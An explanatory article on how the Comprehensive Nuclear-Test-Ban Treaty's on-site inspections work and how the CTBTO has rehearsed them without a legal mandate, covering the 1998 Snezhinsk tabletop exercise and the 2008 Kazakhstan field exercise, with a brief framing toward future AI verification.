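# Rehearsing nuclear test-ban inspections without a legal mandate: the field exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia, and what they offer AI verification

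## What is a test-ban inspection, and why can none be ordered yet?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. Thirty years on, it is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of them have not ratified it. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, commonly called the CTBTO, has built most of the treaty's verification system. That system includes on-site inspections, which search the ground for evidence of whether a nuclear explosion took place, but the Commission can only practise these until the treaty enters into force. It has staged three near-complete simulations, in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and in Namibia in October and November 2026. Anyone hoping to verify a future agreement on artificial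 intelligence would similarly have to prepare intrusive checks before having the right to carry them out.

### The ban and the monitoring network

Article I, as printed in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), bars every party from testing a nuclear weapon by exploding it, and from causing "any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also stop anyone else from setting one off in places it governs or controls. The article sets no minimum size, so on that wording even a nuclear explosion with the force of a few kilograms of TNT breaks the treaty.

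Four things are supposed to catch a violation: a worldwide monitoring network, a procedure by which states ask one another for explanations, on-site inspections, and confidence-building measures that keep ordinary chemical blasts from raising false alarms. Only the network is running today. Its full name is the International Monitoring System, and the Protocol to the treaty provides for 321 stations:

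- 170 seismic stations record tremors in the ground. Fifty of them send data continuously and 120 on request.
- 80 radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of these must also be able to detect radioactive noble gases by the time the treaty enters into force.
- 60 infrasound stations pick up the very low sound waves of an explosion in the atmosphere.
- 11 hydroacoustic stations listen for explosions in the oceans.

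Sixteen laboratories support the radionuclide stations, which brings the total to 337 facilities. CTBTO (2026) counted 307 of them as certified in February. The host states own and operate the stations, which send their data to an International Data Centre in Vienna. Analysts there locate each event and screen out those that look natural or non-nuclear. The Protocol leaves the final judgement on what an event was to the states.

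### Where detection from afar runs out

Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear test, but they also detect earthquakes and chemical explosions. Radioactive debris would show that an explosion was nuclear, but an underground test does not necessarily release any, as Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* pointed out in 2008. If a test is well contained, the network may therefore detect only seismic waves.

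The network is also limited in how small an explosion it can reliably identify. Robert Floyd, the Commission's Executive Secretary, puts the present threshold at an explosion equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT. The designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes, he told Elena Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant during the Namibian exercise. For comparison, he put the Hiroshima bomb at roughly 15,000 tonnes. Floyd expects the network to become more sensitive, but not to get anywhere near zero, because it wasn't designed to. The treaty also forbids explosions below 500 tonnes, and inspections exist largely because the network cannot reliably identify these.

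A dispute in February 2026 shows the problem. American officials accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. One of them, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw, gave the time as 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude as about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd issued two statements, which JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets side by side. On 6 February he said the network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test that day. On 17 February he added that it had detected two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, at the alleged time. The statements are compatible because the events were so far below the threshold that, in Floyd's words, nobody could assess their cause "with this data alone".

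Other evidence has not settled whether China carried out a test. The two events were well over 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, as JIIA notes, which weakens the accusation but does not refute it. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite pictures of the site neither supported nor disproved the American claim. An outside expert told NPR (2026) that a test could be neither confirmed nor denied, while the Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless". Floyd said that the treaty provides tools for such disputes, but that nobody can use them before it enters into force. Even if the treaty had been in force, a request for an inspection made in 2026 would have come more than five years after the events, and some of the evidence of an underground explosion fades within weeks or months.

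### From the request to the first day's work

Under the treaty, any party may request an inspection on the territory of any other. It should first try to resolve the matter by asking the other state for an explanation, which that state must give within 48 hours, but it may request an inspection without waiting for the answer. The request must be based on data from the monitoring network, technical information that a state has lawfully gathered by its own means, or both. A defector's story alone would not qualify. The requesting state must give the estimated place, depth and time of the event with margins of error, map the proposed search area, and hand over all the data it relies on.

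The request goes simultaneously to the Director-General, who will head the permanent secretariat once the treaty is in force, and to the Executive Council, a body of 51 states elected by region. The Director-General has six hours to pass the request to the accused state and 24 hours to inform every other party. The accused state has 72 hours to answer a request for clarification. The Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request. Approval takes at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The accusing and accused states may join the debate but not vote. If a request is frivolous or abusive, the Council may charge the requesting state for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the Council.

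The inspectors must reach the country's point of entry within six days of the Council receiving the request. The Council can take up to four of those days to decide, leaving two for travel, so the secretariat begins to prepare as soon as the paperwork is in order. It has no standing force of inspectors. Arms Control Today explains that the negotiators expected inspections to be rare and provided instead for a pool of trained people from whom the Director-General would draw a team, so those people must also be called in within the six days.

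The Director-General then issues the inspection mandate, the legal order for this one inspection. It specifies the boundaries of the search area, the planned activities, the team members and the equipment. The country under inspection (the "inspected state party" in the treaty) gets at least 24 hours' notice of the team's arrival. At the point of entry, its officials may check the equipment and reject any that falls outside the mandate. Work in the inspection area must begin within 72 hours of arrival. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, the first measurements start nine days after the request and five days after the vote.

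### What the team may do, and for how long

The inspection area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections* compares this to the size of Berlin. That is a lot of ground to search on foot and by helicopter, but it can also be too small. The approximate published coordinates of the two events of June 2020, for example, are about 59 kilometres apart, so no single inspection area could include both points.

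An inspection team may have no more than 40 members in the country at one time, except during drilling, and none may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state.

An inspection may last 60 days, counted from the Council's approval. Within 25 days of that approval the team must send the Council a progress report. The work then continues unless a majority of all members, 26 states, votes within 72 hours to stop it. This reverses the rule at the outset: an abstention on the original request helps the accused state, and an abstention on the progress report helps the inspectors. If 60 days prove too few, the team may ask for up to 70 more, which again takes 26 votes and brings the maximum to 130 days. (The CTBTO brochure ties the longer period to drilling and treats 40 people as an absolute ceiling. The treaty text does neither.)

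The Protocol contains a closed list of techniques and ties them to these periods. Inspectors may use nothing else.

| Period | Permitted techniques | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 days after approval | Position finding from the air and on the ground | To confirm the boundaries of the area and fix locations in it |
| | Visual observation, photography, video, infrared and other multispectral imaging | To spot anomalies and man-made traces |
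| | Gamma radiation measurements | To find and identify unusual radioactivity |
| | Sampling of solids, liquids and gases | To detect anomalies in the environment |
| | Passive seismic monitoring | To record aftershocks, which narrow the search and help show what the event was |
| After the Council lets the work continue: all of the above, and also | Resonance seismometry and active seismic surveys | To find cavities and rubble underground |
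| | Magnetic and gravity mapping, ground-penetrating radar, electrical conductivity measurements | To detect buried objects and disturbed ground |
| Only after a separate vote | Drilling | To obtain radioactive samples from below ground |

The order follows a general rule that the team should start with the least intrusive procedure wherever possible and use more intrusive ones only when necessary. The team has a right to one initial overflight programme of at most 12 hours, with binoculars, cameras and location-finding equipment. The inspected state must consent to further flights and to any flight with gamma or magnetic sensors. Until the continuation period, the team may enter only buildings that give access to a mine or a large cavern. Once that period begins, it must show why it needs to go inside a building.

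A majority of the Council must separately approve drilling, within 72 hours of the team's proposal. A radioactive sample from the site of the explosion would be the closest thing to indisputable proof, but Arms Control Today estimated in 2008 that each hole would cost several million dollars. Inspectors would drill only if they had a good idea of where to put the hole, and the main purpose of the earlier techniques is to work that out.

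Throughout the inspection, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to it. The state may cover equipment, limit what instruments record, and close small areas wholly or in part. These negotiated limits on what inspectors see are called managed access. The state makes the final decision on access, but it must offer other ways to show that it has complied, and it may not use these rights to hide a violation.

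### Inspectors report and states judge

An inspection is meant to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and to collect facts that might help identify who was responsible. The team's report describes the team's activities, its factual findings, how far the inspected state cooperated, and what access the state gave. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The inspected state has 48 hours to comment on the draft, and its comments are distributed with the report.

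Under the treaty, the Executive Council, not the inspectors, judges whether the inspected state broke its obligations. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. The treaty sets no special majority for such findings. The Council's general rule for matters of substance is two-thirds of all its members, so a finding would need 34 votes, four more than it takes to open an inspection. In principle, the inspectors could return with strong evidence and the Council could still fail to agree on what it meant. If the Council concludes that action is needed, it can ask the state to put matters right or refer the case to the conference of all parties, which may suspend the state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures. Either body can take an urgent case to the United Nations.

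### Forty-four ratifications

No inspection can be ordered yet because the treaty is not in force. There is no Executive Council to vote on one, no Director-General to sign a mandate, and no state with a legal duty to let a team in. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. The drafters chose states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and that had nuclear power or research reactors according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The list was meant to ensure that every country with the means to build a bomb would be bound, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

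The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the states it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, as AP reported in April 2026, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The ninth is Russia, which ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. Russia remains a signatory, and Floyd said in the interview with Chernenko that it still runs its 32 monitoring facilities and sends their data to Vienna.

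Outside that group, support is close to universal. Tonga ratified on 7 July 2026, according to the depositary notice, United Nations' *Tonga* (2026). The CTBTO then counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, and Floyd said during the Namibian exercise that one more ratification was near. New ratifications carry some political weight, but only those from the nine states bring the treaty closer to entry into force.

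States have mostly kept to the ban anyway. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* reports fewer than twelve nuclear tests in the past three decades, against more than 2,000 since 1945. That restraint rests on voluntary moratoria, and since late 2025 two governments have spoken openly about ending theirs. President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, observed that the Department of Energy does the testing, that some listeners thought he meant explosions and others missile tests, and that later statements from the administration did not settle which. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny.

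Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied for Moscow that Russia would resume tests only if Washington did so first. Russia has kept to that position. In a late 2026 interview, summarised in Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*, Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov called for strict respect for the moratoria and promised "proportionate" countermeasures if the United States or another country tested. He added that it would be too optimistic to completely rule out a return to testing.

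The Preparatory Commission must have inspections ready despite the long wait for the treaty to enter into force. Article IV requires the verification system to work at entry into force, so the Commission has to learn beforehand how to search 1,000 square kilometres with 40 people. It has been preparing since 1997.

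## On what authority are inspections rehearsed, and who plays which part?

The Preparatory Commission has no right to inspect anyone, but it must prepare for inspections. The treaty's signatories set it up in New York on 19 November 1996. Their resolution, CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), obliges it to make "all necessary preparations" so that the verification system works when the treaty enters into force. For on-site inspections, the Commission must draft a manual and a list of equipment, develop a training programme for inspectors, and obtain and test the equipment.

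These tasks do not include mock inspections, though the list is open-ended. As Arms Control Today points out, the argument for holding them rests on the treaty's standard of a verification system "capable of meeting" its requirements. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the 2014 exercise, made a practical argument to the news agency IPS. He said engineers can build a car's engine, wheels and brakes separately, but cannot be sure the car works until they test it as a whole. An inspection is harder still, he said, because the people involved also interpret the treaty, the Protocol and the manual.

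Every state that signs the treaty belongs to the Commission, whether or not it has ratified. Six of the nine states whose failure to ratify keeps the treaty from entering into force therefore have seats in the body that prepares its inspections. The members share the costs on a scale adapted from that of the United Nations, and a state more than a year behind with its payments normally loses its vote. Members are supposed to decide by consensus. If they cannot, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying to reach agreement, after which two-thirds of those present and voting can decide a matter of substance. Johnson (1996), in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO*, reported that delegates had to suspend the first session on 22 November without agreeing on a budget, a structure or personnel.

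A field exercise therefore needs the members' money as well as their approval. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains that Working Group B, the members' committee on verification, makes proposals, and that an Advisory Group of financial experts advises on the budget. The resolution also allows voluntary contributions, and the exercises have relied on them. According to Arms Control Today, the secretariat spent about $6 million on the 2008 exercise, on top of some $900,000 from the European Union and equipment from eight states. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* gives an estimate of $10.3 million for 2014, including contributions in kind from nine states and the EU.

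The resolution gives the Commission legal standing as an international organisation and the authority to enter into agreements, so it can arrange to hold the exercise in a country that volunteers, and the inspectors enter with that country's consent. Jordan competed with Ukraine and Hungary to host the 2014 exercise, according to Ammon News' *183 countries Jordan to host CTBT inspection exercise*. Namibia offered to host the 2026 exercise, and New Era's *Namibia to support global nuclear test verification efforts* (2025) reports that the Namibian Cabinet approved the exercise. The contracts for accommodation, aircraft and shipping also needed the Namibian government's approval, according to CTBTO.

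### Acting out a request, a vote and a mandate

Each exercise is set in a fictional world where the treaty is in force. In 2008 an imaginary country, Fiducia, accused its neighbour Arcania of a nuclear test and asked for an inspection. The plan in CTBTO (2008) allowed a week in Vienna for the opening steps and then a month in the field.

The Commission has also rehearsed just the opening of an inspection. CTBTO (2023) describes a five-day exercise in Austria in 2012 that ran from the submission of a request to the approval of the mandate. It was the first of several build-up exercises that practised individual phases of an inspection before the full simulation in Jordan. CTBTO's *How does it all start?* appears to describe the same exercise. A fictional state called Equilibria submitted a request, and timing began when the staff acknowledged it. The staff worked at the Commission's equipment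 store in Guntramsdorf, south of Vienna, where they planned the first overflight, prepared 100 tons of equipment for shipping and contacted 120 potential inspectors. A third of them, about 40 people, said they were available. A team can have at most 40 members, so a real Director-General would have had little choice of specialists. Tibor Tóth, then the Commission's Executive Secretary, played the Director-General and signed the mandate.

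The Executive Council is easier to simulate, because a scriptwriter can supply its decision. For a joint exercise in 1998, American and Russian planners wrote mandates that recorded invented votes. One gave 32 in favour, 11 against and 3 abstentions, and the other gave 31, 11 and 5. Approval requires 30 votes, so both requests passed narrowly. Rehearsals like these can show whether staff can meet the deadlines, but they provide no evidence on whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a powerful state.

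### Who plays whom

At Guntramsdorf the participants wore coloured armbands: blue for players, orange for the control team, yellow for evaluators, and green for observers and trainees.

National experts trained by the Commission play the inspectors. The Commission calls them surrogate inspectors because nobody can appoint real ones yet. In 2008 there were 40 of them, from 22 countries, led by Wang Jun. Other experts play the government of the inspected state party, a fictional country. John Walker, a British expert, led the side playing Arcania. His job was to defend Arcania's interests, including its secrets, using the rights the treaty would give it.

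The requesting state has the smallest part, with little to do after it has made its accusation and handed over its data. The treaty lets it propose an observer to accompany the inspectors, but one of the 1998 mandates did not provide for an observer.

The control team has no role within the scenario, but its members know what happened in it. They plant the physical clues, supply data that the instruments cannot collect, and keep the exercise moving. The inspectors are not supposed to learn from anyone what happened until the exercise ends.

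Evaluators follow the players and report to the member states. In 2008 the evaluation team consisted of ten outside experts and secretariat staff, according to Arms Control Today. The plan for 2014 called for an independent team that would combine observation with interviews, questionnaires and a document review, and measure progress on the weaknesses found in 2008. Its independence was limited because the Commission both organised the exercise and would receive the team's findings.

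The host country is separate from the fictional inspected state, so a government can lend its land without being accused of anything. Jordan provided about 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea. Its air force supplied an airframe, and the Commission ran a training course for the Jordanian personnel involved, according to CTBTO. Jordanian representatives also helped experts from other signatory states write the scenario, a role the inspected state would not have in a real inspection.

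### A rulebook that is still a draft

The treaty and its Protocol leave much of the daily procedure to an operational manual. An appendix to the 1996 resolution lists about twenty subjects that the manual would probably have to cover, including points of entry, aircraft routes, the handling of samples and the storage of data after the team has gone home. Arms Control Today reported that by 2005 the draft had reached 766 pages and still contained many unresolved issues. Malcolm Coxhead, who was leading the work in 2008, tried to speed it up with model texts. He hoped the exercise would help Working Group B move beyond what he called its "very theoretical way of thinking".

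The exercise in Kazakhstan needed a manual before the final version was ready, so Working Group B paused its discussions on the full draft and agreed on a 174-page test manual. It contained only a handful of square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording, but several states made clear that they still had reservations about the full draft. The test manual was a sensible way to get 40 inspectors into the field under one set of rules. Their experience can settle only so much, though, because a state that tolerated a procedure in the test manual can still oppose it in the final one.

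The exercise also exposed gaps in the rules. The players had a heated debate over whether Arcania's officials could comment on the progress report before it went to Vienna. It was also unclear whether inspectors who accidentally gathered information outside their mandate should delete everything they had recorded on that outing or only the excess. In a real inspection, the accused state could use such a dispute to delay the work, or even as a pretext to end it. A disagreement over satellite navigation looked easier to resolve. Some states wanted to bar inspectors from using it, in case it helped them pinpoint sensitive sites, but the team used it throughout the 2008 exercise without a problem.

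The draft manual is not binding in 2026. Only the conference of the treaty's parties can approve it, at its first session, which cannot take place until the treaty enters into force. Until then, every exercise has to use provisional rules.

### From a table in Snezhinsk to the Kazakh steppe

The Commission worked up to full simulations, and some of the early practice took place outside it. From 19 to 24 October 1998, American and Russian officials and scientists met in Snezhinsk, a closed city in the Urals with a nuclear weapons laboratory, and rehearsed two inspections indoors. They needed only the agreement of their two governments, neither of which had ratified the treaty yet.

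Each side wrote one scenario and played the accused state in it, while the other side played the inspectors. Two evaluators from each country watched. The game began at the point of entry, and the players had about two and a half days to play through at most the first 25 days of an inspection. They did no fieldwork. The inspectors said where they wanted to fly, place instruments or take samples, and the other side's data team told them what they had found.

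In the Russian scenario, State Y had to explain a seismic event of magnitude 4.0. It claimed to have set off 500 tonnes of chemical explosive in an open-cast mine while testing a cheaper way to crush rock. The American inspectors picked out suspicious places on the map and put two or three seismometers at each of five sites, but none was the right site. On the third and fourth days their instruments registered 84 events, only one of which appeared at two stations. The Russians had filled the data with local noise, such as passing machinery. When the Americans counted only events that several stations had picked up, they found a cluster. They moved about 15 instruments to it and located the nuclear explosion to within 400 metres.

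The American scenario concerned a magnitude 3.6 event in a country called Pacifica, which blamed it on coal miners accidentally detonating all their charges at once. The Russian inspectors assumed that their maps were incomplete and searched systematically. They placed 30 seismometers in a grid, four kilometres apart, enough to cover a little under half of the 1,000-square-kilometre inspection area at a time, and moved about a third of them every two or three days. They began detecting aftershocks almost immediately, but the instruments were too far apart to give a precise position or depth. The team kept extending the grid instead of concentrating on the suspect area. It identified the site only around day 21, when it found that gas from the soil contained argon-37, a radioactive gas that comes almost exclusively from nuclear explosions.

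Both teams found the explosion, but this is weaker evidence for their methods than it sounds. Each scenario contained a nuclear test, so neither team had to show that it could clear an innocent country. Both scenarios also assumed an early leak of argon-37, a gas that may in reality take months to seep to the surface. The accused states also cooperated, and the Americans learned only afterwards that the Russians would have closed certain areas to them.

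The exercise was more useful for finding points on which experts read the same treaty differently:

- The American inspectors spread their 12 hours of overflight across several days. The evaluators, who knew the treaty negotiations well, thought that the negotiators had meant a single early flight, with no right to save unused hours for later.
- The two sides had agreed on 20 seismometers and 10 spares, then allowed the inspectors to use all 30 at once. The treaty does not define a spare. If it can only replace a broken instrument, the Russian grid would have been a third smaller.
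- The inspected state may provide its own camera operator. If there is only one on the flight, inspectors have to choose between video and still photographs.
- The Russian team brought in a mobile laboratory that was not on the approved equipment list. The Americans let it through, but a less friendly host might not have.

National habits also affected the search. The American inspectors paid little attention to places reachable only by forest tracks, because their own country had mostly tested in the open desert of Nevada. A team drawn from many countries may be less likely to overlook such places, but the planners at Snezhinsk pointed out that it may also have fewer people who know what a nuclear test site looks like.

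The format caused some of the problems. Swapping roles made the two sides competitive, and when the American data team was slow, the Russian inspectors suspected deliberate stalling. The evaluators wanted at least four days for an exercise of this size. They found that seismic and radiation data were fairly easy to simulate at a table, but what inspectors would see for themselves was not. Photographs prompted questions about irrelevant details, and written descriptions included only what the writers had thought to mention. The evaluators concluded that realistic practice in visual searching might have to wait for exercises in the field. They recommended sharing the lessons with the Commission and working towards "realistic multilateral trial inspections".

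The Commission built up to that in stages. It ran directed exercises, each testing particular parts of an inspection. Kazakhstan hosted exercises in 1999, 2002 and 2005, and in 2002 experts there practised analysing environmental samples in a laboratory, according to CTBTO (2008). Others tested radiation measurements at Chernobyl in June 2007 and electrical conductivity measurements on a training course in Hungary that October. In June 2008 the staff put up the camp's housing at their headquarters in Vienna to check it. Three months later, they practised nearly all the parts of an inspection together on the steppe.

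### What consent changes

A party to the treaty would have to admit inspectors once the Executive Council had approved the request. The host of an exercise has no such duty, so the players can do only what the real government permits, whatever they argue about Arcania's obligations. The host can refuse a method that the treaty permits, as Kazakhstan did with soil sampling in 2008, and the inspectors cannot appeal to the Council. It can also withdraw altogether. CTBTO's *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025* announced that the Commission had approved Sri Lanka as host, but Sri Lanka later pulled out.

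The findings have no legal force either. If surrogate inspectors prove that a fictional country tested a bomb, no real government is held responsible. The evaluators' report goes to Working Group B, whose members can use it to revise the draft manual, the training or the equipment list, but are not obliged to.

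## What happened in Kazakhstan in 2008?

The Commission's first full simulation was the Integrated Field Exercise 2008, or IFE08. It took three years to prepare and five weeks to carry out, most of them on the former Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The inspectors correctly found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion, as the scenario did not include one. They had much more trouble narrowing their search. Arcania was hiding something, but the treaty does not forbid it.

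### The case against Arcania

In the scenario, the monitoring network recorded a seismic event of magnitude 4.05 on 22 August 2008. Analysts in Vienna placed it in Arcania's Barrier Zone, where the country had tested nuclear weapons before closing the site in 1989. Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from the analysts' estimated location, but its neighbour Fiducia did not believe this. According to *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, an eyewitness account from the camp (Johnson, 2008), Fiducia also cited increased military activity near the site and traces of caesium-137, a radioactive product of nuclear fission, a few days after the event.

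The caesium was weaker evidence than it sounds. CTBTO (2010) lists it among the three substances behind most detections at its real monitoring stations, and attributes those detections mainly to cosmic radiation, old atmospheric tests and Chernobyl fallout stirred up again by the wind. A former test site is an obvious place to find more caesium.

The imaginary Executive Council approved the inspection on 27 August. Arcania agreed to admit the team but turned away Fiducia's observer, Colonel Ayam Aspay, whose name sounds like "I am a spy".

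### Three days to reach the camp

About 200 people took part, including some 50 Kazakhs who provided transport, food, and medical and fire services. Twelve Kazakh ministries helped with the preparations. The secretariat spent about $6 million on the exercise, besides staff time. Tibor Tóth told Working Group B a year later that about a third of the secretariat's staff had worked intensively on it for six months, according to a September 2009 cable from the American mission in Vienna.

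Accounts of the inspection team's size differ, mostly because its membership changed during the exercise. CTBTO counted 39 team members in the camp during the first phase, while Arms Control Today reported that 40 arrived in Almaty. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* gives a total of 49 for the whole exercise, with no more than the permitted 40 in the field at any time, because some specialists went home partway through and others replaced them. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2008* (2009) gives a total of 47 inspectors. The two totals may differ because they used different definitions of an inspector.

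A chartered aircraft flew 50 tonnes of equipment from Vienna to Almaty on 18 August, four days before the fictional tremor. According to the annual report, the whole exercise kept to the treaty's timetable. That may be true of the people, but because the equipment left early, IFE08 did not test whether the Commission could pack and deliver 50 tonnes within six days of a surprise request.

The inspection began on 1 September in Almaty, which stood in for Arcania's capital, Utopium. Team leader Wang Jun handed the mandate to John Walker, who accepted it on Arcania's behalf but complained of an "unwarranted slur on our integrity". Both sides then travelled for 21 hours by train and seven or eight by bus, the last stretch on dirt tracks, and reached the tents on the evening of 3 September.

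Arcania's equipment specialist, Li Hua, started checking the inspectors' containers that same night and found numerous broken seals. The inspectors protested that many had been broken after the containers reached the country. The packing lists did not match the equipment lists either, so Arcania used its right to have instruments tested before they went into the field.

The inspectors entered the inspection area on 4 September, about as late as the treaty's 72-hour rule allows, and set up their first seismic instruments. Equipment checks and safety briefings had already delayed the first overflight. Then rain, gales and freezing temperatures grounded the helicopter, which still had not flown by 6 September. Ground crews went out anyway and came back soaked, but the team had lost its quickest way to get to know the area.

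When the weather cleared, four inspectors took off with cameras, accompanied by two Arcanians who made sure they kept to the agreed route. They could easily see craters, boreholes and derelict buildings below. The Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, 340 of them underground, and about 30 of the boreholes lay inside the inspection area. The team had to find signs of one recent explosion, and the remains of these earlier tests made that harder.

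### Nine days of searching

"We were pressed for time and extended for space," Wang told Arms Control Today. The inspection area measured 25 by 40 kilometres, the largest the treaty allows, and had almost no roads. For safety reasons, Kazakhstan allowed at most six hours of fieldwork a day, and inspectors spent part of that time driving. The planners had also shortened an inspection that could last 60 days or more to 23 days, with field activities on 17 of them.

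The inspectors covered more than 4,700 kilometres on the ground and about 2,570 in the air. According to the annual report, they did 353 hours of inspection work. This total must combine the hours of several groups working at once, because 17 six-hour days come to only 102 hours.

The seismic monitoring went well. The team put out 28 mini-arrays, small clusters of seismometers, where earlier exercises had used single instruments. Wang estimated that they covered 80 to 90 per cent of the area, nearly twice the share that the Russian team's grid covered at Snezhinsk. On 10 and 11 September the network detected and located several small explosions at the edge of the area, each equivalent to some kilograms of dynamite. Local people had apparently set them off. The detections are some of the best evidence from the exercise because the blasts were unscripted and the inspectors did not expect them.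 They show that the network could pick up very small explosions nearby, but they do not prove that it would recognise the aftershocks of a nuclear test.

The inspectors also had to process the data in time for it to be useful. Iranian delegates later argued that processing would take at least ten days, and the secretariat replied that it had taken four or five in Kazakhstan. That was still about half of the nine days the inspectors had in the area before their progress report was due.

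The results after the first week were confusing. In *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania*, Johnson (2008) reported that the team had detected no aftershocks matching the earthquake that Arcania claimed. Taken alone, this counted against Arcania, but the collapse of a cavity left by a nuclear explosion can also cause aftershocks, and the seismic survey had not identified a likely explosion site.

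The radiation measurements were not decisive either. The team found some hotspots, most of which seemed to come from the old Soviet tests, and its readings agreed with a survey of the site made just before the exercise. Wang said, "Had there been OSI-relevant radionuclides present, we would have found them" (OSI means on-site inspection). The readings show that the instruments measured the existing background correctly, but they only weakly support his claim, because there was no fresh debris to find and the control team had to make up the laboratory results for the samples.

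That left visual observation. The progress report of 12 September listed several things that looked out of place:

- trucks and trailers near a borehole, at a construction site where nobody was building anything
- a patch of scraped ground, which might have been an attempt to remove evidence
- an orange trailer and a tent with no obvious purpose in such a remote place
- a new-looking concrete platform, about four metres across, covering a borehole

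These were among a dozen or so suspicious features that the inspectors were meant to find, and Arms Control Today counted their discovery as a success. But the inspectors could not tell whether the objects were related. They named three areas as priorities but refused to rule out the others, which greatly annoyed the Arcanians. The annual report is more upbeat, saying that the team "was able to localize several areas" of interest, which is consistent with not ruling out the rest.

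More time might have helped the inspectors, who filed their report 16 days after the simulated Council approved the inspection. The treaty would have allowed them up to 25 days. The Council let the inspection continue, and the second phase began on 14 September.

### Looking underground

The geophysical methods reserved for the second phase are slow and mostly cover small areas. Matthew Purss, a geophysicist on the team, explained that he and his colleagues relied on the other groups' findings to decide where to work. Because the team had failed to narrow the area in the first phase, the second phase was harder too.

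Ground-penetrating radar examined roughly the top five metres of ground. Inspectors reached depths of about 100 metres by sending a current into the ground through electrodes, and 500 metres or more by using artificial electromagnetic fields. They also looked for magnetic anomalies with hand-held instruments and a sensor hung from the helicopter. The airborne sensor covered most of the 1,000 square kilometres, whereas the other methods covered only small areas.

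The team also sampled for argon-37 in the field for the first time. The gas forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the surrounding rock. Inspectors drilled a hole one metre deep, pumped air out of the soil into large plastic bags, and took it back to a mobile detector from China at the camp. Matjaž Prah, who led the radionuclide group, called argon-37 "something like a smoking gun". The inspectors could practise collecting and handling such samples in IFE08, but the exercise could not show whether they would have detected a real leak.

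The geophysical instruments detected changes that Soviet nuclear explosions had left underground, including changes to the groundwater, although some of the explosions had taken place more than 20 years earlier. This is good evidence that the methods respond to the effects of underground nuclear explosions, and no tabletop exercise could have provided it. It is weaker evidence that the methods can find a hidden test, because many of the old boreholes were visible on the surface and the inspectors already knew that the place was a test site.

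The number of techniques depends on how one groups them. Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues (2009), in *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring*, sort them into four groups: visual observation, passive seismic monitoring, radionuclide measurements and geophysical surveys. A finer count gives eight: position finding, visual observation, gamma measurements, environmental sampling, passive seismic monitoring, magnetic mapping, radar and electrical conductivity. Arms Control Today probably reached its figure of ten by splitting some of these further, for instance by counting aerial and ground magnetic mapping separately. The team did not carry out active seismic surveys, gravity mapping or drilling, so CTBTO was exaggerating when it wrote in its 2009 brochure that the inspectors had used "all possible technical means".

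### The orange trailer

Wang particularly wanted a closer look at the orange trailer and the tent. They stood in a part of the area Arcania had kept closed, and an argument over access there had almost made Wang call off the inspection. On 21 September, with one day of fieldwork left, Walker gave in and invited him to the site, but still would not let him near the trailer. When Wang asked for a soil sample, Walker collected it himself and handed it over.

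Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when a natural earthquake struck on 22 August and set off the alarm. Fiducia was right to be suspicious of its neighbour, but it mistook the earthquake for an explosion. The trailer was for the instruments that would control the test, the tent covered the borehole, and the trench between them was for the cables. The preparations presumably also explain the military activity that Fiducia had noticed.

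The inspectors left without discovering any of this. Both leaders signed the final document, the preliminary findings, which set out only facts. CTBTO later described the result in increasingly firm terms. In its account of the exercise, it concluded that an earthquake had "most probably" caused the suspicious data, and in its brochure it stated that Arcania's explanation "was confirmed". The inspectors had not confirmed it. They had searched for signs of an explosion and found none, but they had not found the aftershocks of an earthquake either.

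Wang called the scenario "very dubious". He said the organisers had told his team to look for signs of an underground nuclear explosion, and then for hidden preparations for one. The treaty does not cover preparations, which leave few traces, because its negotiators thought a ban on them would be too hard to verify. He added that most nuclear-armed states maintain their old test sites, so inspectors could find similar equipment where nobody was about to test a weapon.

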